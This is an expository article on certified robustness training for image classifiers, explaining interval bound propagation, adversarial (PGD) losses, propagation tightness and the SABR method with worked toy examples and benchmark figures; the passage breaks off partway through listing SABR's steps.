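# Mixing adversarial and bound-based losses in certified training

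## Certified robustness, interval bounds and the losses used in training

Certified training is a family of methods for training neural networks so that a computer program can prove they resist small input changes. Most of the work concerns image classifiers. A network that labels nearly every test photograph correctly may still give a wrong answer with high confidence when someone adds a small, carefully chosen perturbation to the pixels. The perturbed image is called an adversarial example. Researchers have proposed many defences, but stronger attacks have broken a fair number of them. A valid proof covers every attack within the stated limits, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

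Training for robustness would ideally minimize the network's loss at the worst allowed perturbation of each training image, but nobody can compute this worst-case loss exactly for networks of a useful size. An attack gives a lower bound on it, and bounding the network's outputs gives an upper bound. Certified training first used upper bounds, because only they carry a guarantee. Later methods gave up that guarantee and combined attacks with bounds. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) class these mixed losses as the more effective group in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training methods. Both groups use a gradient attack, interval bounds, and a training recipe that almost all methods share.

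### Robustness and how to measure it

A classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. For an image x with true class y and a radius ε, the allowed perturbations are all images x′ in which every pixel value is within ε of its value in x. This set is called the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x. It is a box, because each pixel ranges independently over an interval of width 2ε. The classifier is adversarially robust at x if it predicts y for every x′ in the box.

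Logit differences make this easier to work with. For each wrong class i, let

dᵢ(x′) = (score of class i) − (score of class y).

A negative dᵢ means that the true class scores higher than class i, so the network is robust at x exactly when the maximum of dᵢ over the box is negative for every wrong class. The box contains too many points to check one at a time. A 32-by-32 colour image from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 pixel values, so the box around it has 2³⁰⁷² corners.

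Researchers describe a trained network with three percentages:

- Natural accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly.
- Adversarial accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a given attack.
- Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier, meaning a program that looks for a proof, shows that the network gives the correct class for every allowed perturbation.

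The share of images on which the network is robust lies between certified and adversarial accuracy, because a verifier can fail to find a proof that exists and an attack can miss a harmful perturbation.

The gap between certified and adversarial accuracy varies widely. In the experiments of Mao and colleagues, a network trained with interval bounds on handwritten digits reached 93.80% certified and 94.30% adversarial accuracy at ε = 0.3, so its true robust accuracy lies within that half-point range. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, a network trained only against attacks had 72.41% adversarial accuracy and about zero certified accuracy. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each image and certified none of the first ten. That network could well be robust on most of the test images, but there is no practical way to show it.

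Trusting a failed attack is risky even for small networks, because the attack can miss adversarial examples. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) attacked an image of a handwritten eight at ε = 0.1, using 200 gradient steps from each of 10 random starting points. The network still classified the worst image they found as an eight, but an exhaustive search of the same ε-box found an image that it classified as a two.

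### Training against the worst case

Written as an optimization problem, robust training looks like this:

minimize over θ the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over x′ in the box around x of L(x′, y) ]

The symbol θ stands for the network's weights and L for the loss, normally cross-entropy. In terms of logit differences, the cross-entropy is

L = ln(1 + Σ e^dᵢ), with the sum running over the wrong classes.

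The loss is close to zero when every dᵢ is very negative, and grows roughly linearly with the largest dᵢ once that dᵢ is well above zero.

The outer minimization is ordinary training, but computing the inner maximum exactly is as hard as verifying the network exactly. That problem is NP-hard, and every known exact method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Practical training must therefore use an estimate of the maximum.

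The standard estimate from below comes from projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point in the box and repeats the update

x′ ← clip( x′ + η · sign(∇L(x′, y)) ).

Each step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and keeps only the signs. It then moves every pixel by η in the direction that raises the loss, and clips any pixel that has left its interval to the nearest edge. The loss at the final point is the adversarial loss, and adversarial training trains on that point instead of the clean image.

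The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a one-step form that moves from the clean image x to x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)), which is a corner of the box unless some component of the gradient is zero. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, use a variant with a random start and a step long enough to reach the boundary for most of their training runs, but eight steps for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network for every training batch, so the attacks used in training tend to be short. An attack used to evaluate a finished network can be much stronger.

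### Interval bound propagation

The standard upper bound comes from interval bound propagation (IBP). IBP replaces each value in the network with an interval guaranteed to contain it, then propagates these intervals layer by layer to the logit differences.

An interval has a centre μ and a radius r, so it runs from μ − r to μ + r. At the input the centre is the image x and every radius is ε. A linear layer (a convolution counts as one) computes Wz + b from its input z, and the new centres and radii are

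μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The absolute value is there because a weight of −3 stretches an interval by the same amount as a weight of 3. It also means that radii only ever add up. Two inputs whose effects would cancel for real numbers don't cancel for intervals.

The ReLU activation replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves the rest alone. Since it never decreases, it is enough to apply it to the two ends of the interval:

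l = max(0, μ − r) and u = max(0, μ + r),

which gives a new centre (u + l)/2 and a new radius (u − l)/2. An interval that lies entirely below zero shrinks to the single point 0. An interval entirely above zero passes through unchanged. If it contains zero, the ReLU may be on for some perturbations and off for others, and researchers call it unstable.

In centre-and-radius form, each linear layer takes two matrix multiplications, so bounding the whole network takes about as much computation as two forward passes. Gowal and colleagues tighten the bounds by merging the last linear layer with the subtraction that gives the logit differences, so that the intervals go directly into those differences. Suppose a hidden neuron with the interval [0, 2] feeds both the true class and a wrong class with weight 1. Its contribution to the logit difference is always exactly zero. But if one bounds the two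 scores separately and then subtracts the lower end of the true score from the upper end of the wrong one, the neuron contributes 2.

Earlier attempts to train networks with interval bounds had given unstable results, and most researchers expected that good certified accuracy would need tighter bounds that took more computation. Gowal and colleagues found that a network trained with interval bounds adapts to them, so that bounds too loose to be useful for an arbitrary network become fairly tight after training. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 8/255, their method left 67.96% of test images without a proof of robustness, down from 78.22% for the best earlier single network. The method lowers natural accuracy.

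### Toy network A

Interval bounds are not always loose. Mao and colleagues illustrate them with the function 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where both inputs range over [−1, 1]. The sum lies in [−2, 2], the ReLU output in [0, 2] and the result in [0, 2], and this is the exact range. Looseness appears when two neurons depend on the same input and meet again further on. Toy network A is about the smallest example that shows it:

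z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

d = z₁ + z₂ − 2.5

There is only one wrong class, so there is one logit difference, d. The input is (0, 0) and ε = 1, so x₁ and x₂ again range over [−1, 1]. At the input, both hidden neurons equal 0 and d = −2.5, so the network classifies it correctly by a wide margin.

The true maximum of d is −0.5, which is negative, so the network is robust. When both ReLUs are on, z₁ + z₂ = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2. When only one is on, the sum is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, which is also at most 2. So d is at most 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and it equals −0.5 along the whole edge x₁ = 1.

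Interval bound propagation goes as follows.

| Stage | Centre | Radius | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs x₁, x₂ | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | [−1, 1] each |
| Before the ReLUs | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 | [−2, 2] each |
| After the ReLUs (z₁, z₂) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | [0, 2] each |
| Logit difference d | 1 + 1 − 2.5 = −0.5 | 1 + 1 = 2 | [−2.5, 1.5] |

The upper end is 1.5, which is positive, so the intervals prove nothing. The lower end is exact, because d equals −2.5 at the centre. The upper end is too high by 2. For d to reach 1.5, z₁ and z₂ would both have to equal 2, but z₁ = 2 only at the corner (1, 1) and z₂ = 2 only at the corner (1, −1). Each interval is correct on its own, but the bound on d ignores the fact that z₁ and z₂ depend on the same inputs. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, work through a similar two-input network in which the true maximum is −0.3 and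 the interval bound is 0.6. In deep networks these errors compound from layer to layer.

### The order of the three losses

The interval bounds turn into a training loss in the obvious way: insert the upper bound of each dᵢ into the cross-entropy. The result is the IBP loss. For any network and any input,

adversarial loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ IBP loss.

The left inequality holds because the attack returns a point inside the box, and the loss there can't exceed the maximum over the box. It can fail if the attack is allowed to leave the box. For the right inequality, De Palma and colleagues assume that the loss depends only on the logit differences dᵢ and rises whenever one of them rises. Cross-entropy satisfies both conditions. Each dᵢ is at most its upper bound, so the loss at every point in the box is at most the loss computed from the upper bounds.

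The right-hand inequality has a second source of slack when there is more than one wrong class. The perturbation that most favours class 3 is usually not the one that most favours class 7, but the IBP loss adds up the worst values for all classes as though one image produced them all. Even exact bounds on each dᵢ would therefore give a loss somewhat above the worst-case loss.

For toy network A, which has one wrong class, the cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^d). At the clean input it is 0.079. The worst-case loss is ln(1 + e^−0.5) = 0.474, and the IBP loss is ln(1 + e^1.5) = 1.701. The boundary between a right and a wrong answer, d = 0, corresponds to a loss of ln 2 = 0.693. The worst-case loss is below this boundary, but the IBP loss for the same network is above it.

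The adversarial loss depends on where the attack starts. In one quarter of the box, where x₁ is negative and larger in magnitude than x₂, both ReLUs are off and the gradient is zero. PGD started there never moves, and the adversarial loss stays at 0.079. From the interior of the other three quarters, enough steps lead to the edge x₁ = 1, where the loss is 0.474, the exact worst-case loss. FGSM started from the clean input also fails to move, which is a small argument for random starts. Both ReLUs have an input of exactly 0 at that point, and common software sets the slope of a ReLU at 0 to zero.

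Interval bound propagation can serve as an incomplete verifier as well as a source of training losses. An incomplete verifier bounds the logit differences over a simplified set that encloses the network's possible outputs. If all the upper bounds are negative, robustness is proved. Otherwise the case stays undecided, as with toy network A, which is robust although the intervals can't show it. A complete verifier would settle the case by finding the true maximum, or at least its sign. Most current complete verifiers use branch and bound, which splits a hard problem into easier subproblems. They settle every case given enough time, but the time can grow exponentially, so in practice researchers set a limit. Gowal and colleagues, for instance, gave their exact solver ten minutes per image, tried a less computationally demanding relaxation when it ran out, and counted the image as vulnerable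 if that failed too. A published certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier and the time limit as well as the network, and the same network can score higher with a better verifier.

### The usual test settings

Papers on certified training report results on a small set of benchmarks. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a radius of 2/255 equals two steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. The last column gives the natural accuracy that Mao and colleagues obtained by training the standard network without regard to robustness.

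| Dataset | Content | Radius ε | Natural accuracy, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, 10 classes | 0.1 and 0.3 | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs, 10 classes | 2/255 and 8/255 | 91.27% |
| TinyImageNet | Colour photographs, 200 classes | 1/255 | 47.96% |

The MNIST radii are much larger than the others because MNIST digits are close to pure black and white and stay legible after a large shift in brightness. Researchers report TinyImageNet results on the validation set because the test set's labels aren't public.

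The standard network is CNN7, which is very small compared with current image models. It has five convolutional layers (with 64, 64, 128, 128 and 128 filters), a fully connected layer of 512 neurons and a final classification layer.

### The shared training recipe

Nearly all methods that build on interval bounds also use the training procedure from *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021). Before that work, a good CIFAR-10 result took 2,000 to 3,200 passes over the training data (epochs). One 2,000-epoch schedule spent 900 epochs on a warm-up that raised ε slowly from zero, because training could easily diverge or get stuck without a long warm-up. Shi and colleagues found two causes of this instability.

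One problem is that the intervals explode in an untrained network. In a layer where every neuron has n inputs, the interval width grows on average by the factor (n/2) · E|W|, where E|W| is the mean absolute weight. The factor of one half is there because the ReLU removes half the width on average. The popular Xavier initialization, designed for ordinary training, gives a growth factor of √n/4. In CNN7 on CIFAR-10, this is about 6 to 8 for the later convolutional layers and 45 for the fully connected one. Over the whole network, the intervals widen by a factor of more than 100,000. Drawing the weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation √(2π)/n prevents this, because then E|W| = √(2/π) · √(2π)/n = 2/n and the growth factor is exactly 1.

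The other cause is that training can easily lower the IBP loss by switching ReLUs off, since a neuron that is always off has an interval of width zero. But a dead neuron contributes nothing to classification. In one CIFAR-10 experiment without batch normalization, over 90% of the ReLUs were permanently off by the end of training. Batch normalization rescales the inputs of each layer to a stable mean and spread, here measured on the unperturbed images. Adding it after every layer except the last reduced the share of dead ReLUs to about 76%.

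On CIFAR-10, the 160-epoch schedule starts with one epoch at ε = 0, raises ε to its target over the next 80 epochs, and trains at the target for the remaining 79. During the ramp-up, ε grows exponentially at first, which keeps it small for a while, and then linearly. Two extra penalties apply during the ramp-up and shrink to zero as ε approaches its target. The tightness penalty applies to layers whose average interval is more than twice as wide as the input interval. The other applies when always-on and always-off neurons contribute very unequally to a layer's mean and variance. On MNIST, the training radius is larger than the test radius (0.2 for 0.1, and 0.4 for 0.3) to reduce overfitting.

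Shi and colleagues also measured how much each part contributes on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with interval bounds as the verifier. Plain IBP training without batch normalization gave a certified accuracy of 30.6%. Using batch normalization throughout raised it to 33.0%, and the complete recipe raised it to 34.4%. The new initialization didn't help by itself, since adding it to batch normalization without the two penalties gave 32.4%. With the penalties, it added about three quarters of a point. These are averages over five runs that typically varied by about 0.3 points, so the contribution of the initialization is real but small. The evidence for the time saving is much clearer, as training was 20 to 60 times faster than with the earlier schedules.

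The 2021 training loss has no ℓ1 penalty, but later papers commonly add one, a small multiple of the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Müller and colleagues use a coefficient of 10⁻⁵ on MNIST at ε = 0.1 and 10⁻⁶ at ε = 0.3. Mao and colleagues use the penalty to counter overfitting, and raise or lower the coefficient by orders of magnitude until training and validation performance roughly agree. The penalty plausibly also helps the bounds directly, because shrinking the absolute weights in the radius formula r′ = |W| r shrinks the intervals.

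## Unsound training losses and the over-regularization they are meant to cure

The IBP loss is a sound training loss because it is at least as large as the worst-case loss for every network and every input. A loss that can fall below the worst case, such as the adversarial loss, is unsound. Certified training can use an unsound loss without invalidating its proofs, and there is a decent argument that doing so produces better networks.

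### Where the guarantee comes from

The verifier runs on the weights after training, and its proof does not depend on the loss that produced them. Toy network A is robust at (0, 0) because the maximum of d over the box is −0.5, and this would still be true if the same weights had been chosen at random.

An unsound training loss can't make a certificate false. It can produce a network that isn't robust, or one that is robust but hard to certify, and certified accuracy is low in either case. Müller and colleagues state that the loss in their method SABR, which propagates a small box around an adversarial example instead of the full box, is not sound in general. They certify the trained networks with MN-BaB, a complete verifier based on branch and bound, which has to cover the full box.

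A low value of an unsound loss does not prove robustness, so giving up soundness loses one convenience of the IBP loss. If the IBP loss on an image is below ln 2, then the sum of e^uᵢ over the wrong classes is below 1, where uᵢ is the upper bound on dᵢ. Every uᵢ must then be negative, which proves robustness for that image.

An unsound verifier is much more serious, because it can declare a network robust when it isn't. The simplest example is a program that runs an attack and reports "robust" whenever the attack fails. It would have wrongly passed the handwritten eight of Gowal and colleagues. Bugs and rounding errors can have the same effect in a program that is sound in theory. Incomplete verifiers don't have this problem, since they never prove a false claim.

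Randomized smoothing gives probabilistic certificates, whereas those for SABR and its relatives are deterministic. Smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. The guarantee applies to the voting classifier and holds only with high probability because it rests on a random sample of votes. This uncertainty comes from certification, not from the training loss. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that smoothing scales to larger networks than bound-based certification does, but adds work to every classification. Müller and colleagues put the extra running time at about a factor of 100.

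### The argument for an unsound loss

The SABR paper and *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) make much the same argument. Interval bounds overstate the worst case, and the overstatement grows with the depth of the network and the size of the box. A network trained against these bounds uses much of its capacity to keep the intervals narrow, which reduces accuracy. Researchers call this over-regularization. Tighter bounds reduce the overstatement, but networks trained on them tend to perform worse because the loss is harder to optimize. The remaining option is to train on an estimate between the attack and the interval bound.

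On small networks, an exact solver can find the true worst case, so it is easy to confirm that the bounds overstate it. Mao and colleagues did this for a three-layer network. The interval bound was above the exact worst case on every test image. SABR's estimate was too high on some images and too low on others, and its mean error was about six times smaller than the interval bound's.

However, Gowal and colleagues found that networks trained with interval bounds adapt to them, so the overstatement may be mostly gone by the end of training. There is good evidence for this. Müller and colleagues took an IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 34.97% at ε = 8/255 under interval bounds and certified it again with MN-BaB, a far more precise verifier. The certified accuracy rose only to 35.30%. They also found that DeepPoly, a tighter bounding method, did not give an IBP-trained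 network a lower robust loss than plain intervals did.

But the bounds in that experiment are tight because training changed the network to suit them. Interval arithmetic itself is as crude as before. The first premise is therefore best read as a claim about networks in general, including the accurate ones we would like to train. Whether the adaptation is harmless depends on what the network loses as a result.

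### How boxes grow

By the formula r′ = |W| r, if every input to a linear layer has the same radius δ, then output neuron j has the radius

δ · Σₖ |Wⱼₖ|.

The sum is the ℓ1 norm of row j of the weight matrix, a multiplier that is the same for every image and every δ. Each linear layer multiplies the radius again, so the radius grows exponentially with depth if the multipliers stay above 1.

Müller and colleagues report that most linear and convolutional layers have growth factors between 10 and 100, but their own measurements only partly support this. The table gives the mean row norm for each layer of CNN7, trained in three ways on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, with batch normalization merged into the preceding layer.

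| Layer | Trained with PGD | Trained with SABR | Trained with IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 4.56 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Convolution 2 | 11.88 | 3.21 | 2.54 |
| Convolution 3 | 11.29 | 4.19 | 17.81 |
| Convolution 4 | 20.86 | 4.48 | 6.60 |
| Convolution 5 | 22.47 | 5.62 | 31.77 |
| Fully connected | 30.60 | 19.52 | 32.25 |
| Output | 40.07 | 34.32 | 97.20 |

The range of 10 to 100 fits the network trained only against attacks. In the SABR-trained network, the convolutional layers average between 0.7 and 5.6.

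Multiplying the values in each column gives a rough estimate of the effect over seven layers. The product for PGD is about 350 million. If each of the six ReLU layers halves the radius, the total growth is still above 5 million, and an input radius of 2/255 becomes an output radius of about 43,000. The same calculation for SABR gives an output radius of about 20. Only the orders of magnitude are meaningful, because a product of averages isn't an average of products, but a gap of three orders of magnitude is hard to dismiss. The calculation doesn't work for the IBP column because nearly three quarters of that network's ReLUs stay off over the whole box, so many of the large weights in its later layers multiply an interval of width zero.

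The size of the box matters at the ReLU layers. For a ReLU whose input interval has centre c and radius δ, the output radius is 0 if the neuron is always off (c ≤ −δ), δ if it is always on (c ≥ δ), and (c + δ)/2 if it is unstable.

Now let δ grow slightly. The output radius of an always-off neuron stays at zero, that of an unstable neuron grows half as fast as δ, and that of an always-on neuron grows exactly as fast. Averaged over the distribution of centres, the output radius therefore grows at the rate

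½ · P(−δ < c < δ) + P(c > δ).

This rate changes as more neurons become unstable. A neuron centred at −δ moves from rate 0 to ½, and one centred at +δ drops from 1 to ½. If p is the probability density of the centres, the rate changes by ½ · (p(−δ) − p(δ)) per unit of δ.

The box growth theorem of Müller and colleagues follows directly. It assumes that the centres lean negative at every distance from zero, so that p(−z) > p(z) for all z > 0. The rate of growth then always increases, and for any two radii δ′ > δ,

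mean output radius at δ′ > mean output radius at δ + (δ′ − δ) · (rate of growth at δ).

In other words, the curve lies above all its tangents. This is the sense in which the mean output radius grows super-linearly.

Shi and colleagues had assumed a symmetric distribution, for which the average growth factor is exactly ½ at every radius. That assumption is reasonable for an untrained network, but after training, most ReLUs are inactive. On unperturbed images, Müller and colleagues counted 73.8% inactive ReLUs in an IBP-trained network, 64.1% in a SABR-trained one and 63.5% in a PGD-trained one. These shares make the theorem's assumption of asymmetry plausible but don't establish it, because the theorem needs the asymmetry at every distance.

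Suppose that three quarters of the centres are spread evenly over [−1, 0] and the remaining quarter over [0, 1]. The mean output radius is then 0.25δ + 0.125δ² for δ up to 1, which is 0.375 at δ = 1 and about 0.026 at δ = 0.1. Reducing the input radius to a tenth therefore reduces the mean output radius of this one layer to about a fourteenth.

Under the theorem's assumption, a layer's growth factor starts at the share of active neurons when the box is tiny and never exceeds ½. In a network with 26% active ReLUs, the factor can therefore slightly less than double in each layer. Over six such layers, these increases could still compound to a factor of about 50, on top of the ordinary proportional growth.

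Müller and colleagues then measured how the robust loss depends on the size of the propagated box. The loss appeared to grow exponentially over a wide range for the SABR- and IBP-trained networks, but only slightly faster than linearly for a PGD-trained network. They attribute this to the 65.5% of the PGD network's ReLUs that are unstable over the full box, since the boxes of unstable neurons already grow at the constant rate of ½. This somewhat weakens the premise, because the super-linear effect is smallest in the networks with the largest boxes. The case for smaller boxes still holds, since even with linear growth, an input box a tenth of the size gives an output box about ten times narrower. Growth becomes super-linear as training with boxes stabilizes the ReLUs.

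A bigger gap in the argument is that a wide box isn't necessarily a loose one. If a network really stretches its inputs by a factor of 1,000, the exact bounds are wide too, and interval arithmetic hasn't overstated them. Showing that the overstatement grows requires comparing the interval bounds with the exact ones.

### Propagation tightness

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) defines propagation tightness, τ, as the radius of the smallest box that contains all the true outputs, divided by the radius of the box that interval propagation gives. It equals 1 when the interval bounds are exact and is near 0 when they are very loose.

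For a network made only of linear layers, both radii have simple formulas. With two layers and the same radius ε for every input,

exact radius = |W₂W₁| ε and interval radius = |W₂| |W₁| ε.

Only the exact calculation multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, which lets contributions of opposite sign cancel.

Exact bounds are intractable for ReLU networks, so Mao and colleagues use a local version of tightness. They fix each ReLU in its on/off state at the image x, delete the ones that are off, and calculate the ratio for the remaining linear network. Strictly, this is the tightness for an infinitely small box. They compared it with exact values from a solver on small networks. On MNIST, the error was at most 0.5% for radii up to the training radius of 0.05, and 2.2% at twice that radius.

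In toy network A, both ReLUs are on at the point (0.5, 0), and d = 2x₁ − 2.5. Over a small box of radius δ around this point, d has an exact radius of 2δ. Each hidden neuron has an interval radius of 2δ, and these add up to 4δ, so the tightness is 2δ/4δ = 0.5. At the point (0, 0.5), the second ReLU is off, which leaves d = x₁ + x₂ − 2.5. The exact and interval radii are then both 2δ, so the interval bound is exact and the tightness is 1.

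By this measure, the claim about depth holds up well for untrained networks. Two linear layers with random Gaussian weights have an expected tightness of about √(π/(2n)), where n is the number of neurons between them. For 500 neurons this is 0.056, so the interval box is about 18 times too wide. Each further pair of layers multiplies tightness by another such factor, so it falls exponentially with depth. Tightness doesn't depend on the scale of the weights, so the initialization of Shi and colleagues, which keeps the intervals from exploding, can't make them any tighter relative to the true output ranges.

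### What narrow intervals cost

The IBP loss depends on an upper bound for each logit difference, which is the centre of the difference's interval plus its radius. The centre measures how well the network classifies the middle of the box, and the radius measures how much the output might vary. Müller and colleagues show that the largest of these upper bounds approximates the loss on a misclassified or barely classified image to within ln n for n classes, so training can reduce the loss by lowering either term. Gradient descent lowers whichever is easier to lower, and the loss does not distinguish real variation from variation added by the interval arithmetic.

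Suppose we train toy network A to lower its interval bound from 1.5 to −0.5, its true maximum. One way is to halve the output weights, so that d = 0.5 · (z₁ + z₂) − 2.5. The interval bound becomes 0.5 · 4 − 2.5 = −0.5, but the true range of d shrinks from [−2.5, −0.5] to [−2.5, −1.5]. The network now responds half as strongly to its inputs, even though d already stayed at or below −0.5 in the original network.

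Exact interval bounds would restrict a network even more. Mao and colleagues show that the bounds of a two-layer linear network are exact only if, for each input and output, all paths between them through the hidden layer contribute with the same sign. So in a network with d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in the overall matrix can be chosen freely, or 19 of 100 when d = 10. Ordinary ReLU networks never have to meet this condition exactly, but it indicates the direction in which the IBP loss pushes them.

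Mao and colleagues trained CNN3, a convolutional network with three layers, on CIFAR-10 using IBP, SABR and PGD at radii ε from 0.00001 to 0.05. With IBP and SABR, which use interval bounds, tightness rose with ε until it reached 0.98, at which point the bounds were almost exact. With PGD, tightness barely changed. The tight networks had much lower natural accuracy. At radii up to 0.005 (about 1.3/255), high tightness also reduced certified accuracy. From 0.01 (about 2.6/255) upwards, it increased certified accuracy because the tight networks were so much easier to certify.

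Mao and colleagues also prove that IBP training increases tightness, but only for deep linear networks and under fairly restrictive assumptions, one of which is that tightness is the same for every input-output pair. Under those conditions, a small gradient step on the difference between the IBP loss and the ordinary loss never lowers tightness, to first order. The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem that the claim holds for ReLU networks.

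They then compared five training methods on a four-layer network. COLT combines attacks with a bound that doesn't use intervals, and IBP-R adds a weak interval-based penalty to adversarial training.

| Training method | Tightness at 2/255 | Natural accuracy at 2/255 | Tightness at 8/255 | Natural accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% | 0.007 | 69.3% |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 0.057 | 51.7% |
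| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 0.124 | 51.4% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 0.950 | 48.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 0.977 | 42.2% |

At both radii, the tighter the network, the lower its natural accuracy.

Training for robustness lowers accuracy to some extent whatever the method. The PGD network never sees an interval bound, yet it loses about 12 points of natural accuracy when the radius goes from 2/255 to 8/255. Müller and colleagues make a similar point: a robust network has to ignore fine detail that helps with classification. A sceptic could also argue that the 18-point gap between PGD and IBP at 2/255 comes simply from making the network one that a verifier can handle.

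At 2/255, the SABR network had 12.6 points more natural accuracy than the IBP network and also higher certified accuracy (57.7% against 51.3%), so the IBP network's additional tightness did not give it higher certified accuracy. At 8/255, SABR had 6 points more natural accuracy and practically the same certified accuracy (31.2% against 31.0%). Certification requires some regularization, but IBP applied more than it needed to at both radii.

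Other measurements in the SABR paper are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Müller and colleagues compared the gradient of each method's training loss with the gradient of the ordinary loss on clean images. The cosine similarity was 0.56 for IBP and 0.81 for SABR, where 1 means the gradients point in the same direction. On clean images, 35.9% of the SABR network's ReLUs were active, close to the PGD network's 36.5% and above the IBP network's 26.2%.

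If over-regularization is a shortage of usable capacity, larger networks should suffer less from it. Mao and colleagues tested this with versions of CNN7 from half to 16 times the standard width. As width increased, tightness gradually fell and IBP-certified accuracy on the training set rose steadily, which means the narrower networks were failing to fit even the images they had seen. Adding layers raised accuracy only up to a depth of seven, after which it dropped. On test images, extra width added at most about 1.2 points of certified accuracy. Doubling the width of the IBP network at 8/255 lowered its certified accuracy from 34.17% to 33.98%, although Mao and colleagues write that the benefit appeared in every setting.

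The over-regularization explanation is weakest at the larger radius, 8/255, where SABR's tightness is 0.950, nearly as high as IBP's. The two methods with much looser networks, COLT and IBP-R, did very well at 2/255, with published certified accuracies of 60.7% and 62.0%. At 8/255 they reached only 26.7% and 27.9%, below plain IBP. A network seems to need nearly exact interval bounds to do well at this radius, or at least no method in this comparison did well without them.

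SABR's tightness rises from 0.182 to 0.950 because SABR propagates a much larger box at the larger perturbation radius. Mao and colleagues varied both ε and the subselection ratio λ, which is the radius of the propagated box divided by ε, and found that tightness depends mainly on λε, the radius of that box. In the main SABR experiments on CNN7, Müller and colleagues used λ = 0.1 at ε = 2/255 and λ = 0.7 at ε = 8/255, so the box's radius was 28 times as large in the second case. At 8/255, SABR is therefore much closer to IBP than its name ("small adversarial bounding regions") suggests.

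### Why tighter bounds don't solve the problem

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the crudest of several convex relaxations, which enclose a network's possible outputs in a simple convex shape. Jovanović and colleagues trained the same MNIST network with a range of them at ε = 0.3. IBP gave a certified accuracy of 86.8%, and the tighter relaxations gave between 69.8% and 83.7%. This is a paradox, because they also prove that with a perfect optimizer, a strictly tighter relaxation would do at least as well. hBox is strictly tighter than IBP but did worse, so the gap must come from imperfect optimization. They attribute it to two properties of the loss that IBP avoids. The first is discontinuity. DeepPoly bounds an unstable ReLU from below with one of two lines, whichever leaves less area, and a tiny change in a weight can switch the choice. For the one-neuron network ReLU(x + w) + 1 with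 x in [−1, 1], the lower bound jumps from 1 to 0 as w rises past zero, and the gradient does not reflect the jump. The second is sensitivity, meaning that the loss bends sharply as the weights change, which creates more poor local minima where gradient descent can get stuck.

This premise depends on the optimizer, so a better optimizer could overturn it. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) replace the loss at the current weights with its average over small random changes to the weights. They prove that this average is continuous and differentiable under mild conditions. In their main comparison, ordinary gradient training gave 91.23% certified accuracy with IBP and 90.04% with DeepPoly. With smoothing, DeepPoly reached 91.53% or 91.88%, depending on how they estimated the smoothed gradient, and IBP got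 worse. So tighter bounds can give higher certified accuracy once the loss surface is smooth enough, though the gain over ordinary IBP is only about half a percentage point. The amount of smoothing must also be tuned, since too little leaves the bad minima in place and too much flattens the loss. The premise still holds for ordinary gradient descent, but not for every way of training with tight bounds.

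### An estimate between the attack and the bound

The conclusion, once tighter bounds are ruled out, is that networks should be trained on a loss between the adversarial loss and the IBP loss. SABR obtains such a loss by shrinking the input box. Other methods run attacks on hidden layers or take a weighted combination of the two losses.

The premises don't determine how far to lower the loss, and it can be lowered much too far. In *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, Mao and colleagues trained MNIST networks at ε = 0.3 with TAPS, a method that uses interval bounds for the first layers and an attack for the rest. Trained on the TAPS loss alone, the network had 98.5% natural and 94.5% adversarial accuracy, but MN-BaB could certify only 17.5% of the images it processed. It took 817 seconds per image on average and covered only part of the test set within the two-day limit.

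To correct this, they put some of the interval bound back by multiplying the TAPS loss by the IBP loss and adjusting how much each contributed to the gradient. At the best setting, certified accuracy was 93.62%, compared with 93.15% for IBP alone, and verification took 6.9 seconds per image instead of 2.3. When they gave the TAPS loss still more weight, natural accuracy kept rising for a while, but certified accuracy fell to 82.67% and then to 45%.

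## Propagating a small box around an adversarial example (SABR)

SABR lowers the IBP loss by computing interval bounds over a smaller box. An attack determines the small box's position, and the subselection ratio λ sets its size. In 2022, Müller and colleagues reported that SABR beat every earlier certified training method in both natural and certified accuracy on all the usual benchmarks. That lead shrank once Mao and colleagues tuned the older methods equally carefully.

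### From an image to a loss

For each training image x with true class y, SABR computes its loss in five steps:

1. Run PGD in the ball of radius ε around x, and call the final point x*.
2. Set the radius of the small box to τ = λε.
3. Project x* into the ball of radius ε − τ around x, by moving every pixel that lies outside this ball to the nearest edge. The result, x′, is the centre of the small box.
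4. Propagate the box of radius τ around x′ through the network with IBP. This gives an upper bound uᵢ on each logit difference dᵢ.
5. Compute the cross-entropy from these bounds, ln(1 + Σ e^uᵢ).

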